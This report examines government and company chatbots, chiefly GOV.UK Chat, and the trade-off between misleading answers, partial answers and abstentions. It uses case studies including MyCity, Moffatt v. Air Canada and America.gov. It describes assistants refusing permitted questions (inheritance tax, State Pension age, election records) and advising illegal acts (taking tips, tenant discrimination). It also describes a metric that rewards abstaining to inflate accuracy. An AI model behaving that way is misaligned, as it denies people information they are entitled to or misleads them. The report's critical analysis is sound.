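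The check before release is harder to assess because its full rules are in a private file. The technical documentation, *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, describes a checking model that returns either a pass or the numbers of the rules the draft broke. Its examples of banned content are personal data, advice on illegal acts and political rhetoric. The system record also lists advice in general, tone and quality. None of the published examples involves comparing each claim with the passages, so outsiders can't tell whether the check would catch "Approval takes 28 days".

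In October 2025, GOV.UK Chat used Claude Sonnet 4 to write its answers. In tests by Itai and colleagues, that model over-abstained far more often than GPT-5. GOV.UK Chat's rate may be quite different because it uses different instructions and documents, but it is reasonable to check its results for over-abstention.

### From the 2023 prototype to the 2026 rule

The first public test, in late 2023, used an OpenAI model and whole pages instead of passages. Some pages were too long for the system to process, so users got no answer even though GOV.UK had one. *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (Government Digital Service, 2024) also reports a few invented answers, mostly to ambiguous or inappropriate questions. The team concluded it needed other ways to redirect people when GOV.UK couldn't answer their question.

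For the web pilot, which began in November 2024, the team added rules to help the system decide which questions to answer. The team also limited the scope to business questions and put links to the chatbot on selected business pages (Government Digital Service, *We’re running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat*, 2024).

Ross Martin, a tax information website, published two of the pilot's replies. Its writer asked whether a director's shares in a new company were "employment related", a term from tax law. The chatbot replied that it couldn't answer and asked what the term meant. The writer then named the relevant part of the Income Tax (Earnings and Pensions) Act 2003 and got nearly the same reply. Ross Martin credited the chatbot with not inventing anything but found it unhelpful. The request for clarification implied that better wording would produce an answer, but the cause may have been a gap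 in the guidance or a failed search. If the chatbot had replied "I could not find guidance on employment-related shares", the writer could have stopped after one question.

By the second pilot, in the GOV.UK app in October 2025, the system could ask clarifying questions before it tried to answer. The team also designed the router to offer people a next step when the system couldn't do what they asked, such as give advice. If GOV.UK didn't have a complete answer, the system could give a partial one and direct users to the most relevant guidance.

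In May 2026, the Government Digital Service published the rule behind this design: if guidance on a topic is limited, or a question is out of scope, a partial response that acknowledges the limitation, or no answer, is better than misleading information. The rule doesn't rank a partial response against no answer, so it doesn't determine which to send the trader who asks about the market stall. It appears in a list of lessons from developing the system, without figures on how users responded to either.

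### What the pilots measured

The two pilots differed in size, methods and participants. People came to the web version from business pages, while the app version covered all topics.

| | Web pilot | App pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 10,136 | 641 |
| Questions asked | 23,838 | 2,670 in four weeks |
| Answers reviewed | 1,084 question-answer pairs and 419 conversations | Answers to 1,338 in-scope questions |
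| Survey responses | 576 | 45 |
| Usage data | 4,764 user journeys | All 641 users |
| Direct observation | 99 usability tests with five timed tasks each, and 15 week-long diaries with interviews | 12 people |
| Other work | Close reading of 29 conversations | 144 people gave feedback on answers at four speeds and in three response modes |

The headline ratings come from the smallest survey, which 45 app users answered. Of these, 33 (73%) found GOV.UK Chat useful and 29 (64%) were satisfied with it. Because the sample is so small, the true figures could plausibly be from 59% to 84% for usefulness and from 50% to 77% for satisfaction. Only 7% of the people with access responded, and they may not be typical. The published summary does not include matching figures from the 576 web surveys.

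These ratings had barely changed in two years. In 2023, nearly 70% of 157 respondents found the prototype's responses useful and just under 65% were satisfied, although its developers considered it too inaccurate for GOV.UK. The later system gave better answers but took longer, 10.7 seconds on average, and the wait may have offset some of the improvement. Another possible explanation is that users mostly can't tell how accurate an answer is. In the food-truck study by Łajewska and colleagues, errors had no significant effect on satisfaction. The two groups of GOV.UK respondents were too small and too different to show which explanation is right.

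### Why 90% accuracy is hard to interpret

The accuracy score rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90% across all topics. Subject experts and automated tools produced the scores. Over this period the team replaced OpenAI's models with Anthropic's, changed how it split pages and widened the scope from business to everything on GOV.UK, so the rise doesn't show which change helped.

It also doesn't show how far misleading answers fell. Assessors count an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards of published content, and the Government Digital Service explains that "inaccurate" answers are often ones that cover some but not all aspects of a question. All of these replies to the stall question might therefore get the same mark:

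- "Approval takes 28 days."
- "Register your food business at least 28 days before you start trading."
- "Register your food business at least 28 days before you start trading. I could not find how long councils take to decide on a stall licence."

The first reply is false, the second leaves out the licence without saying so, and the last is the kind of partial answer that the May 2026 rule recommends.

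How well the assistant is doing its job depends heavily on whether its inaccurate answers are misleading or only partial. If it answers 88 of 100 in-scope questions with 90% accuracy, about 79 answers are accurate and 9 are not. If all 9 are misleading, and a misleading answer does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, the total score is 79 − 36 = 43. If all 9 are honest partial answers worth half a correct one each, the score is about 84. Abstaining on the 9 would give 79. The 90% accuracy figure alone therefore doesn't show whether the assistant was right to answer those 9 questions or should have abstained.

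The scoring also creates an incentive to abstain rather than give a partial answer. If unanswered questions don't count towards accuracy, an assistant could raise its accuracy from 90% to 100% by replacing those nine honest partial answers with abstentions. Its answer rate would fall from 88% to 79%, and nine people would no longer get the half of the answer that GOV.UK did have.

The GOV.UK Chat team should be able to report factual accuracy and factual completeness separately, since they are separate items among its six evaluation criteria and its automated tests measure both. The published summaries combine them into one number. A separate completeness score would still need to be split between answers that state what they leave out and answers that don't.

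### Clarifying questions and the answer rate

The team added clarifying questions because some people in the web pilot phrased their questions in ways the system couldn't answer with confidence, and some of them got no answer at all. In the 2023 test, the system had the opposite problem and answered ambiguous questions with invented facts. Asking users what they mean could reduce both problems.

The answer rate for in-scope questions is now 88%. The published summary doesn't give the rate from before GOV.UK Chat began asking clarifying questions, so their effect is unknown. It's also unclear from the summary whether a clarifying question or a partial answer counts as an answer. If a clarifying question does, the rate could rise even if no more users got the information they asked for, because a user who doesn't reply to the question gets no answer.

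The 88% figure covers only in-scope questions. Reviewers looked at 1,338 of these from the app pilot, almost exactly half of the 2,670 questions people asked. If these were all the in-scope questions, and not just a sample, the assistant answered only about 44% of everything it received. That wouldn't necessarily be a fault, because the other half might include greetings and jokes as well as real questions about things GOV.UK doesn't cover. But people with real questions outside the scope also get no answer, and the 88% doesn't count them.

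Kowalczyk, in *'Active listening' for chat interfaces*, describes a related government team's review of 200 real question-answer pairs from a RAG system connected to all GOV.UK content. When the system answered straight away, it often misread what the user needed, handled only one of several requests or added redundant information. The team identified at least eight ways to improve the replies, including asking clarifying questions, prioritising between several requests and offering helpful alternatives.

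One of the real replies was probably an over-abstention. A user asked what the State Pension age is, and the system replied that it didn't have specific information but that the user could check on GOV.UK. Kowalczyk's sketch of a better reply gives the age as 66 for most people, rising gradually to 67 between May 2026 and March 2028. The original reply would be easy to mistake for a good abstention because it was polite and included a useful link. The system didn't need to ask a clarifying question, since a general answer with the dates would have served almost everyone.

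Another user asked for the latest accounts of a local Scout group. The system did not provide them and suggested searching GOV.UK or making a freedom of information request, neither of which was likely to produce them. The sketched alternative does not provide the accounts either, but it directs the user to the charity register, which is likely to have them and where anyone can see a charity's total income and spending.

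### Questions that need personal records

Some people in the pilots wanted to speak to an adviser who could see their records. Better search or wording can't meet that need, because GOV.UK Chat has no access to the information people give to government services. For example, it can explain how to claim a tax refund but can't find out why a particular refund is late.

Comments under the Government Digital Service (2025) post on the chatbot's future show how common such requests can be. The post invited government departments to collaborate, but most commenters were members of the public who wanted help with their own affairs. One couldn't log in to a childcare account, and another wanted to cancel a visa application and get a health fee back. Staff couldn't resolve these cases either, so they gave the contact page for the right office or asked which service the person meant. Their replies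 are good examples of an abstention with a specific pointer, although the commenters were not using the chatbot.

The team plans to connect users to a department's own support staff within the same interface. It was exploring this in December 2025 and still described it as a longer-term aim in March 2026. Without a handover, the user has to find the office, wait in a queue and explain the problem again. A working handover would make abstention much more useful, which under Chow's rule would justify a higher threshold for answering.

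### Trust in the GOV.UK name

The early tests also showed that an official name can make users take a warning less seriously. The Government Digital Service reported in January 2024 that some users underestimated or dismissed the risk of error because they associated GOV.UK with credibility and a duty of care.

The Government Digital Service's *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) lists three mistaken beliefs that people held in later research. Some thought an answer would be wrong only if they had asked the question badly, some thought it couldn't be wrong because the information came from GOV.UK, and some thought they would spot any error. The belief about GOV.UK is the most troublesome for partial answers, because it encourages people to treat them as complete.

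The team first put warnings on the start page, then on a separate page before the chat, but neither was effective enough. It replaced them with a series of timed messages, ending with a choice between "I understand" and "tell me more". After these changes, just under 80% of research participants understood that answers could contain inaccurate information. This was much higher than before, although the earlier tests had asked about it in a slightly different way. More than one in five participants still missed this point just after reading the warnings.

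Users who know that errors are possible may still not check an answer. Each answer includes links for checking it, and testers valued them partly as a sign that the answer was trustworthy, so a link can reassure people who never open it. The published results don't give the share of users who followed a link.

The app has a shorter introduction, with three screens that cover the chatbot's purpose and scope, the risk of mistakes and the use of conversation data (Government Digital Service, *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app*, 2026). The post doesn't report whether app users understand the risk as well as the earlier participants did. Users said that the chatbot felt more capable than they had expected from government, which could make them less cautious.

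The government's launch press release, *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support*, promises "clear, reliable answers instantly", but the Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat* (2025) terms and conditions make users responsible for checking every answer.

### Results since the launch

The chatbot became available in the app on 26 March 2026 without publicity and officially launched on 14 May. By then more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions, and the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reported "the same level of performance" as in the recent pilot. National Technology News' *UK government launches Claude-powered AI chatbot* reported this as 90% accuracy, but the launch post gives no figure. A July update from the Government Digital Service (2026) mentions thousands of users, and the August post is about design, but neither gives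 a new accuracy score or answer rate.

In March 2026 a minister told Parliament that the government assesses the chatbot through user testing and "independent evaluation". The answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), doesn't name the evaluator or give any accuracy results.

Outside organisations have also run small tests. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which publishes tax guidance for people on low incomes, asked the chatbot common tax questions in May 2026. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) describes some of the answers as good. When asked whether £5,000 of bank interest required a tax return, the chatbot correctly gave the £10,000 threshold and added that other factors could still require one.

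When asked about giving a house to a sister, GOV.UK Chat replied that no capital gains tax would be due. Tax law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, so there may be tax to pay. Another user question was whether someone with a £33,000 pension had to return a winter fuel payment. The reply began with "No", although the £35,000 limit applies to total income and the person might have had other income. It then suggested checking this, but LITRG worried that people would read only the first line. Opening with "No, if your total income is £35,000 or less" would have put the condition in that line.

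The team is considering showing the beginning of an answer while the model is still writing the rest, which tested well with users. This needs care because people would see "No" before the condition attached to it, and the system could no longer check a complete draft before releasing it. The team acknowledges that it would have to redesign some of its safety checks.

LITRG thought accuracy on its tax questions was below 90%, but it gave no count and noted that its sample was much smaller than the government's.

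Which?, a consumer organisation, found both over-caution and omissions. When its writer asked how to reduce inheritance tax, the chatbot replied several times that it couldn't answer or give advice. One message said the response might be "unclear or misleading" or might amount to professional advice, and suggested rephrasing the question. The writer couldn't tell which reason applied, and rephrasing didn't work. GOV.UK has pages on inheritance tax, including the rules on gifts, so a partial answer could have set out those rules without recommending anything. The safety checks stopped all 508 attempts to trick the chatbot during the pilots, but that figure doesn't show how many ordinary questions they also stopped.

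On rental income, the chatbot gave the tax-free allowance and reporting limits correctly. It left out that landlords must choose between the allowance and deducting their actual expenses, and it didn't mention new digital reporting rules. When the writer asked about those rules directly, the chatbot explained them in detail. The first answer was therefore incomplete even though the information was in the corpus, and nothing alerted the reader to the omissions. The May 2026 rule doesn't address this problem because it concerns cases where guidance is limited.

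Users bear most of the cost of such mistakes. Which? explains that people who act on a wrong answer still owe the tax and may face a penalty. HMRC is bound by incorrect advice it gives only in narrow circumstances, and the repeated reminders to check the guidance make it harder for users to argue that they reasonably relied on the chatbot.

People can also disagree about the quality of individual answers. The tax expert Dan Neidle told *The Times* that the chatbot gave "misleading" answers to tax questions, particularly on childcare, and seemed to be giving advice. The responsible department told *National Technology News* that the responses to his questions were appropriate.

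### Comparisons the pilots did not make

None of the published results compares different replies to the same question. In ordinary use, people who got no answer had asked different questions from those who got one, probably harder or vaguer ones. If they were less satisfied or more likely to give up, the cause could be their questions rather than the replies. The usability tests gave everyone set tasks, but the published account doesn't describe assigning some people a partial answer and others an abstention.

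In its study of answer speed, the team found that people were more satisfied when simulated answers arrived faster. The team could have used the same method to compare partial answers with abstentions.

The Government Digital Service found the chatbot faster and easier than browsing GOV.UK alone, but only "comparable to using GOV.UK Search". This suggests that a user who gets an abstention can search instead with little loss of speed or ease, if the answer is somewhere on GOV.UK. The finding doesn't cover whether people ended up with the right answer.

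Those users mostly need help from a person. The government has said helplines will remain available to those who need them, but it also expects the chatbot to reduce calls. ICAEW finds it unclear whether the chatbot is meant to add to other forms of contact or replace them. If helplines became harder to reach, an abstention would leave people worse off than it did during the pilots.

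## Cases in which official and company assistants misled or withheld

Individual cases can show what happened to someone who acted on a wrong reply, sometimes including the exact amount of money involved. GOV.UK Chat's accuracy figure can't show this because it is an average. A case proves that a failure can occur and often shows how, but it can't show how frequently, because nobody counts the ordinary replies. Even an assistant that is 99.9% accurate gives a thousand wrong answers per million questions, so reporters can still find failures.

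Known cases also tend to involve misleading answers. There would probably be more reports of harmful answers than of harmful abstentions even if both did equal damage, because someone who follows a wrong answer may have a screenshot or receipt as evidence and a company to blame. A person who reads "I can't answer that", gives up and misses a deadline has little to show a reporter or a court, and may never connect the loss with the assistant.

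### MyCity and advice to break the law

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot for business owners in 2023, using Microsoft's Azure AI system. Two news organisations, The Markup and THE CITY, tested it the following year. According to VICE's *Zohran Mamdani discontinues NYC's troubled chatbot*, the chatbot told landlords how to discriminate against tenants with Section 8 vouchers, a federal rent subsidy. It also told business owners they could legally take some of their employees' tips. New York law forbids both practices.

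The complete answer to the question about tips is "no", so a partial answer would have had nothing useful to leave out. Abstaining and sending the owner to the state's labour department would have avoided the false statement, but it would have been over-abstention if the city's pages covered the rule. We can't tell from the wrong reply alone whether the search missed the right page or the model contradicted it. Better search would fix a missed page, but catching a contradiction requires checking the draft reply.

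The reporters were testing the chatbot, so these replies don't identify a worker who lost tips because of it. But the earlier threshold calculation counted only the harm to the person asking, and here most of the harm would fall on waiters and tenants who never see the reply. Suppose a correct answer benefits the owner by 1 and a wrong one harms the owner by 1, through the risk of a penalty. The threshold for answering is then 0.5. If the wrong answer also harms the staff by 8, the threshold should be 0.9. User ratings wouldn't reflect the harm to staff, since an owner who is told that taking tips is legal may be delighted and has little reason to check.

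The city kept the chatbot online after the investigation and changed its warning. The old warning was that the chatbot might "occasionally produce incorrect, harmful or biased content". THE CITY's *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active* (2024) reports that in the new one, the city called the chatbot a beta product whose responses could be "inaccurate or incomplete". The city also told users to always check the information through the links or on its business website, and not to treat responses as legal advice. The chatbot was still encouraging illegal behaviour at the time.

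Like any general disclaimer, the new warning couldn't help an owner tell the false answer about tips from a correct one about a permit. Owners who followed it also had to do the research they had presumably hoped the chatbot would do.

Almost two years later, the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, announced he would end the chatbot. He called it "functionally unusable" while blaming his predecessor for a $12 billion budget gap, according to City & State's *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026). The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that he put its cost at about half a million dollars and that, at the end of January, the city had no date for taking it down. VICE has since described it as discontinued.

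The chatbot was a small part of the MyCity system. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* found that the whole system had cost $100 million so far and that the city had managed it poorly. Neither the audit's finding nor the mayor's budget argument includes an error rate for the chatbot, so its closure isn't evidence that most of its answers were wrong.

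### Moffatt v. Air Canada

One customer did act on the reply from Air Canada's chatbot. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares, reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had "already travelled" could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue.

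The words "bereavement fares" in that reply linked to a page that contradicted it by excluding requests made after travel, according to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Moffatt bought two one-way tickets for about 1,640 Canadian dollars in total, applied for the reduction within a week and spent months corresponding with the airline. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed to the link, and the airline still didn't pay.

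The tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, found negligent misrepresentation, meaning that the airline gave misleading information without reasonable care and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay $650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of $812.02.

Almost any other reply would have been better:

| Reply | Example | Probable effect |
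|---|---|---|
| Full answer | "You must request the reduced fare before you travel." | Moffatt requests it first, or doesn't fly at the full price |
| Partial answer | "Air Canada has reduced bereavement fares. I could not find whether you can claim one after travelling, so ask before you book." | Moffatt knows what to ask |
| Abstention with a pointer | "I can't answer that. See *Bereavement travel*." | Moffatt has to open the page with the rule, or phone |

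The full answer would have been best because the airline's own page contained the rule. Moffatt also phoned Air Canada on the day of the chatbot's reply and learned that each fare would be about $380. There is no evidence that the employee mentioned claims after travel, and Moffatt had no obvious reason to ask about them, since the chatbot had apparently answered that question. Being able to ask a person therefore doesn't reliably correct a wrong answer, because users may ask only about what still seems uncertain. The partial answer in the table would have given Moffatt a reason to ask about the missing rule during that call.

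The case is weak evidence about language models, though. The airline gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, and the conversation took place before ChatGPT's release. The reply may have been prewritten text that nobody compared with the policy page.

### What the ruling implies for links and disclaimers

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the company responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page. It also rejected the argument that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on another page of the site, because the airline hadn't explained why customers should trust that page more than the chatbot or have to check one against the other.

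The law firm Lerners writes that Moffatt didn't read the linked page. The tribunal's decision doesn't mention this, and its reasoning doesn't depend on it. The link was on the name of the fare, not on the false claim about the 90-day period, so a reader could easily have taken it for general background. Linking the claim itself would have helped a reader who doubted it, but the reply gave little reason for doubt.

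A publisher is in a much better position to check a reply against the linked page, because it can do so before any customer sees it. One check on a standard reply protects everyone who receives it. Links still help readers who want more detail or have doubts, but a publisher can't rely on them as its main protection against false answers.

The ruling did not decide whether a clear warning next to the chatbot would have protected Air Canada. The airline tried to rely on the terms of its tariff, the contract that governs its fares, but never submitted the relevant part, so the tribunal rejected the defence for lack of evidence. Business Law Today notes that this was not a court decision. The legal academic Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis, though he expected many similar disputes.

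The Moffatt ruling may also be less useful to people who rely on a government chatbot. The airline owed Moffatt a duty of care because of their commercial relationship, which users of a free official service usually don't have with it. GOV.UK Chat's users, for example, have little protection if it gives them wrong tax advice. People could therefore have less chance of compensation for a wrong answer from an official assistant, even though they may have more reason to trust it.

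Kevin Kim, the New York commissioner whose office worked on MyCity, mentioned the Air Canada case at a panel discussion. "That can't happen to government," he said, because government must not lose that kind of trust "even one time" (The Markup, *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active*, 2024). This supports caution about which questions an official assistant answers, since a warning that answers may be wrong does little for trust once somebody has followed a wrong answer.

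### America.gov and questions it stopped answering

The US government launched America.gov on 29 September 2026. Its chatbot uses Gemini, from Google, and Grok, from Elon Musk's AI company, and is advertised as answering only from official government sources. President Trump has long claimed falsely that fraud cost him the 2020 election. When asked on launch day about widespread fraud, the chatbot answered that official federal assessments "did not find fraud at a scale that changed the outcome". The next day it declined to answer the same question, according to *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), an AFP report in The Straits Times.

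The change was uneven. ABC News' *Trump touts America.gov, but government-sourced AI answers undercut many statements* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes refusals that began while Trump was still speaking at the launch. *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026) describes different replies to different users the following day.

| Time | Question | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| 29 September, at first | Was there widespread fraud in 2020? | Not enough to change the outcome |
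| 29 September, during the launch event | Who won in 2020? Was Trump impeached? | Could not answer "political questions" |
| 30 September, morning | Who won in 2020? | Declined for some users, "Biden" for others |
| 30 September | Was there widespread fraud in 2020? | No "political commentary or analysis of past elections" |
| 30 September | Was inflation under Biden the worst ever? | No, according to official price data |
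| 30 September, late afternoon | Who won in 2020? | Biden |

An assistant abstains for lack of support when no passage in its documents answers the question. America.gov had already answered from official records, and those records were still available when it later refused. The refusals are better described as a scope limit on political subjects, whether someone set that limit deliberately or the models applied an existing instruction inconsistently.

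Adding a document is one way to tell whether an assistant refused because it lacked information or because a rule excluded the subject. If it can't find how long a stall licence takes, adding a page with the processing time should produce an answer, but if a rule excludes the subject, more pages will make no difference. A user can't run this test, so the refusal has to make the reason clear.

America.gov's wording did this only in part. It didn't falsely claim that there was no information, but it treated a request for official findings as a request for political commentary. In one question, Lotz asked specifically what official government documents say about the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, and the chatbot still replied that it answered only questions about the US government. Someone who has doubts about the 2020 election result could take such a reply to mean that the government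 has no settled position.

A service that mainly helps people with passports and benefits can reasonably exclude elections, but it should do so consistently and name an office that publishes the results. A partial answer that gave the public record and withheld only commentary would have been better here: "Official federal assessments did not find fraud at a scale that changed the outcome. I don't comment on political arguments about the election." The reports don't identify anyone who suffered a loss because of the refusals, so the harm is that users may have been left with a false belief, rather than a documented cost like Moffatt's.

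Nobody outside the government has established why the replies changed. Fortune blamed the White House in its headline for Weissert (2026), *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020*. AFP reported that it was unclear whether the administration had changed the settings, and the White House promised only that the site would "continue to be updated". The General Services Administration didn't immediately respond when Lotz asked about the chatbot's restrictions.

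Lotz also quotes technical explanations. David Nesting, a former deputy chief information officer at the government's personnel office, suggested that these questions might be close to the point at which a model refuses them as too political, so that chance decides whether it answers. Gemini and Grok might also respond to them differently, or users might receive stored replies, which America.gov can reuse for up to two hours. Stored replies could explain why two people saw different answers at the same time, but not what caused the first refusal. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an AI evaluation foundation, also thought chance could be responsible, but added that the restrictions could be shaping answers to suit the president or his party.

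A few screenshots can't show whether the assistant's rules changed or its answers just varied as usual. To tell the difference, testers would need to ask the same questions many times a day, in the same words and in new sessions. Even if they found a clear change on a particular day, they wouldn't know who made it or why. The publisher would have to release a dated record of changes to the assistant's instructions, which would also let users see which subjects the assistant excludes.

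### Faithful answers from pages that are wrong

An assistant that answers every question using only what its documents support can still mislead people if those documents are wrong. Gounder (2026) raises this problem in *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*. Gounder, a doctor and CBS News medical correspondent, asked the chatbot 37 questions on autism, vaccines and other subjects no later than the day after its launch, and found both right and wrong answers. The chatbot's health answers cite agencies run by health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., including the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

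Gounder's questions covered subjects where errors would matter and were not a random sample of what people ask. Even a random sample of 37 questions would be too small to rule out a serious problem. If all 37 answers had been right, the true error rate could still plausibly have been as high as 8%.

An official source can become wrong, as the CDC's page on autism and vaccines did in November 2025. Until then, it began by stating that studies had found no link between vaccines and autism. According to The Spokesman-Review, the new version begins by claiming that "vaccines do not cause autism" is not an evidence-based statement, because studies haven't ruled out the possibility. KEYT's *CDC website changed to include false claims that link autism and vaccines* (2025) reports that the page also claims health authorities have ignored studies supporting a link.

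Studies have repeatedly found no link between vaccines and autism, and the head of the Food and Drug Administration, another agency under Kennedy, had recently said he didn't think vaccines cause autism. A health department spokesman still defended the change as reflecting "gold standard, evidence-based science". Senator Bill Cassidy called any statement that childhood vaccines are unsafe or cause autism "wrong, irresponsible", and several leading autism organisations condemned the page, according to KFF Health News.

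Suppose a parent asks an assistant limited to this page whether vaccines cause autism. The reply "Studies have not ruled it out" would be faithful to the source but give the parent a false idea of the evidence, and the parent might then delay a child's vaccinations. The reply would pass nearly all the usual safeguards, because the page is relevant, it contains an answer and the claim matches the text. A rule to use the newer page when two conflict would make matters worse, since the older version was accurate.

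The page is also awkward to split into passages. Its old heading, "Vaccines do not cause autism", remained with an asterisk. According to a note at the bottom, the CDC had kept the heading because of an agreement with Cassidy, the chair of the Senate health committee. An assistant could find the heading without the note and give the correct answer, or find the opening paragraph and give the misleading one. Attaching headings to passages keeps GOV.UK's food registration rule with the nations it covers, but here it would produce a passage that contradicts its own heading.

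A partial answer wouldn't solve the problem, because the page appears to answer the whole question. Abstaining would avoid repeating the claim, but the assistant would need something outside the passages to show that the page was unreliable. The model's training data may have included the research, but a model that relied on its training over the documents would also reject correct pages with newer rules.

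Naming the source helps a little. America.gov began its launch-day answer on climate change with "Federal climate-science pages say", so readers at least knew whose position it was. If a page is disputed, the assistant could also give the date it was last changed. But an official name can also make a false claim more persuasive. KFF's *AI in Health Care Moves Toward More Autonomous Roles* (2026) describes recent research suggesting that people may be more willing to share false claims attributed to authoritative sources.

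Reviewing the documents is the more reliable remedy. A hospital that runs its own assistant can have its doctors exclude a page or add a correction. A government that publishes both the page and the assistant has less reason to do so, especially if it changed the page deliberately. Outside testers can only report the result.

Official sources can also disagree without either being simply false. When the Associated Press asked about the Pentagon, America.gov replied that it was the headquarters of the Department of Defense. Trump had signed an order the year before to rebrand the department as the Department of War. Giving both names would have taken a few more words and avoided suggesting that only one was in official use.

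### When guidance makes the law look simpler than it is

Guidance can mislead even when the source pages are accurate and the search works. In *Automated Legal Guidance* (2020), the American law professors Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky examined government tools that answer legal questions, such as the US tax authority's Interactive Tax Assistant. They argue that these tools rely on "simplexity", their term for presenting complex law as if it were simple without changing the law itself.

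Their earlier work on tax publications describes three ways this happens: guidance may present a disputed point as a clear rule, add the agency's own interpretation, or omit exceptions. As a result, a taxpayer might give up a deduction that a court would have allowed, or claim one that the law doesn't support. People with professional advisers can find out that the law is uncertain, but people who rely on free guidance may never learn this.

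This is a particular problem for a document-limited assistant because the guidance has usually been simplified before the assistant searches it. If courts disagree about a rule but the guidance gives only the agency's view, every retrieved passage will support a confident answer, and none will show that anything is missing. The assistant can mention the dispute only if the publisher includes it in the corpus, for example in a note that a page gives the agency's interpretation and that courts haven't settled the point.

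Agencies do have good reason to simplify, though. Few people could apply a tax statute to their own affairs, and an agency can't give everyone a lawyer. Plain guidance is quick and free, and for someone with ordinary circumstances it may be entirely correct. Suppose a short rule is right for 980 of 1,000 readers, and a longer version with every exception is right for all of them but confuses 100. The short rule leaves 80 more people with the right answer, but it also leaves 20 confidently wrong, and those 20 may have the most money at stake.

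Often the assistant can keep the short rule and identify those 20 by adding one line, such as "This applies if your only income is a pension", so that other readers know to look further. If there are dozens of exceptions, the assistant would have to ask about the user's circumstances or refer the user to an adviser.

British tax advisers have warned of some of these problems in GOV.UK Chat, but not all of the problems they raised are examples of simplexity. The answer about giving a house to a sister got a settled rule wrong, and the one about the winter fuel payment stated its condition too late. Neither question required the chatbot to resolve a legal dispute, so both errors should be easier to fix than the ones that most concern Blank and Osofsky.

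In a July 2026 article for tax professionals, LITRG warned that the chatbot's responses can seem authoritative without fully reflecting the tax rules. It recommended using the chatbot mainly to find relevant guidance and checking every answer before acting on it. This is sensible advice for advisers, who know which details to check, but it is harder to follow for someone who doesn't know that a gift can count as a sale.
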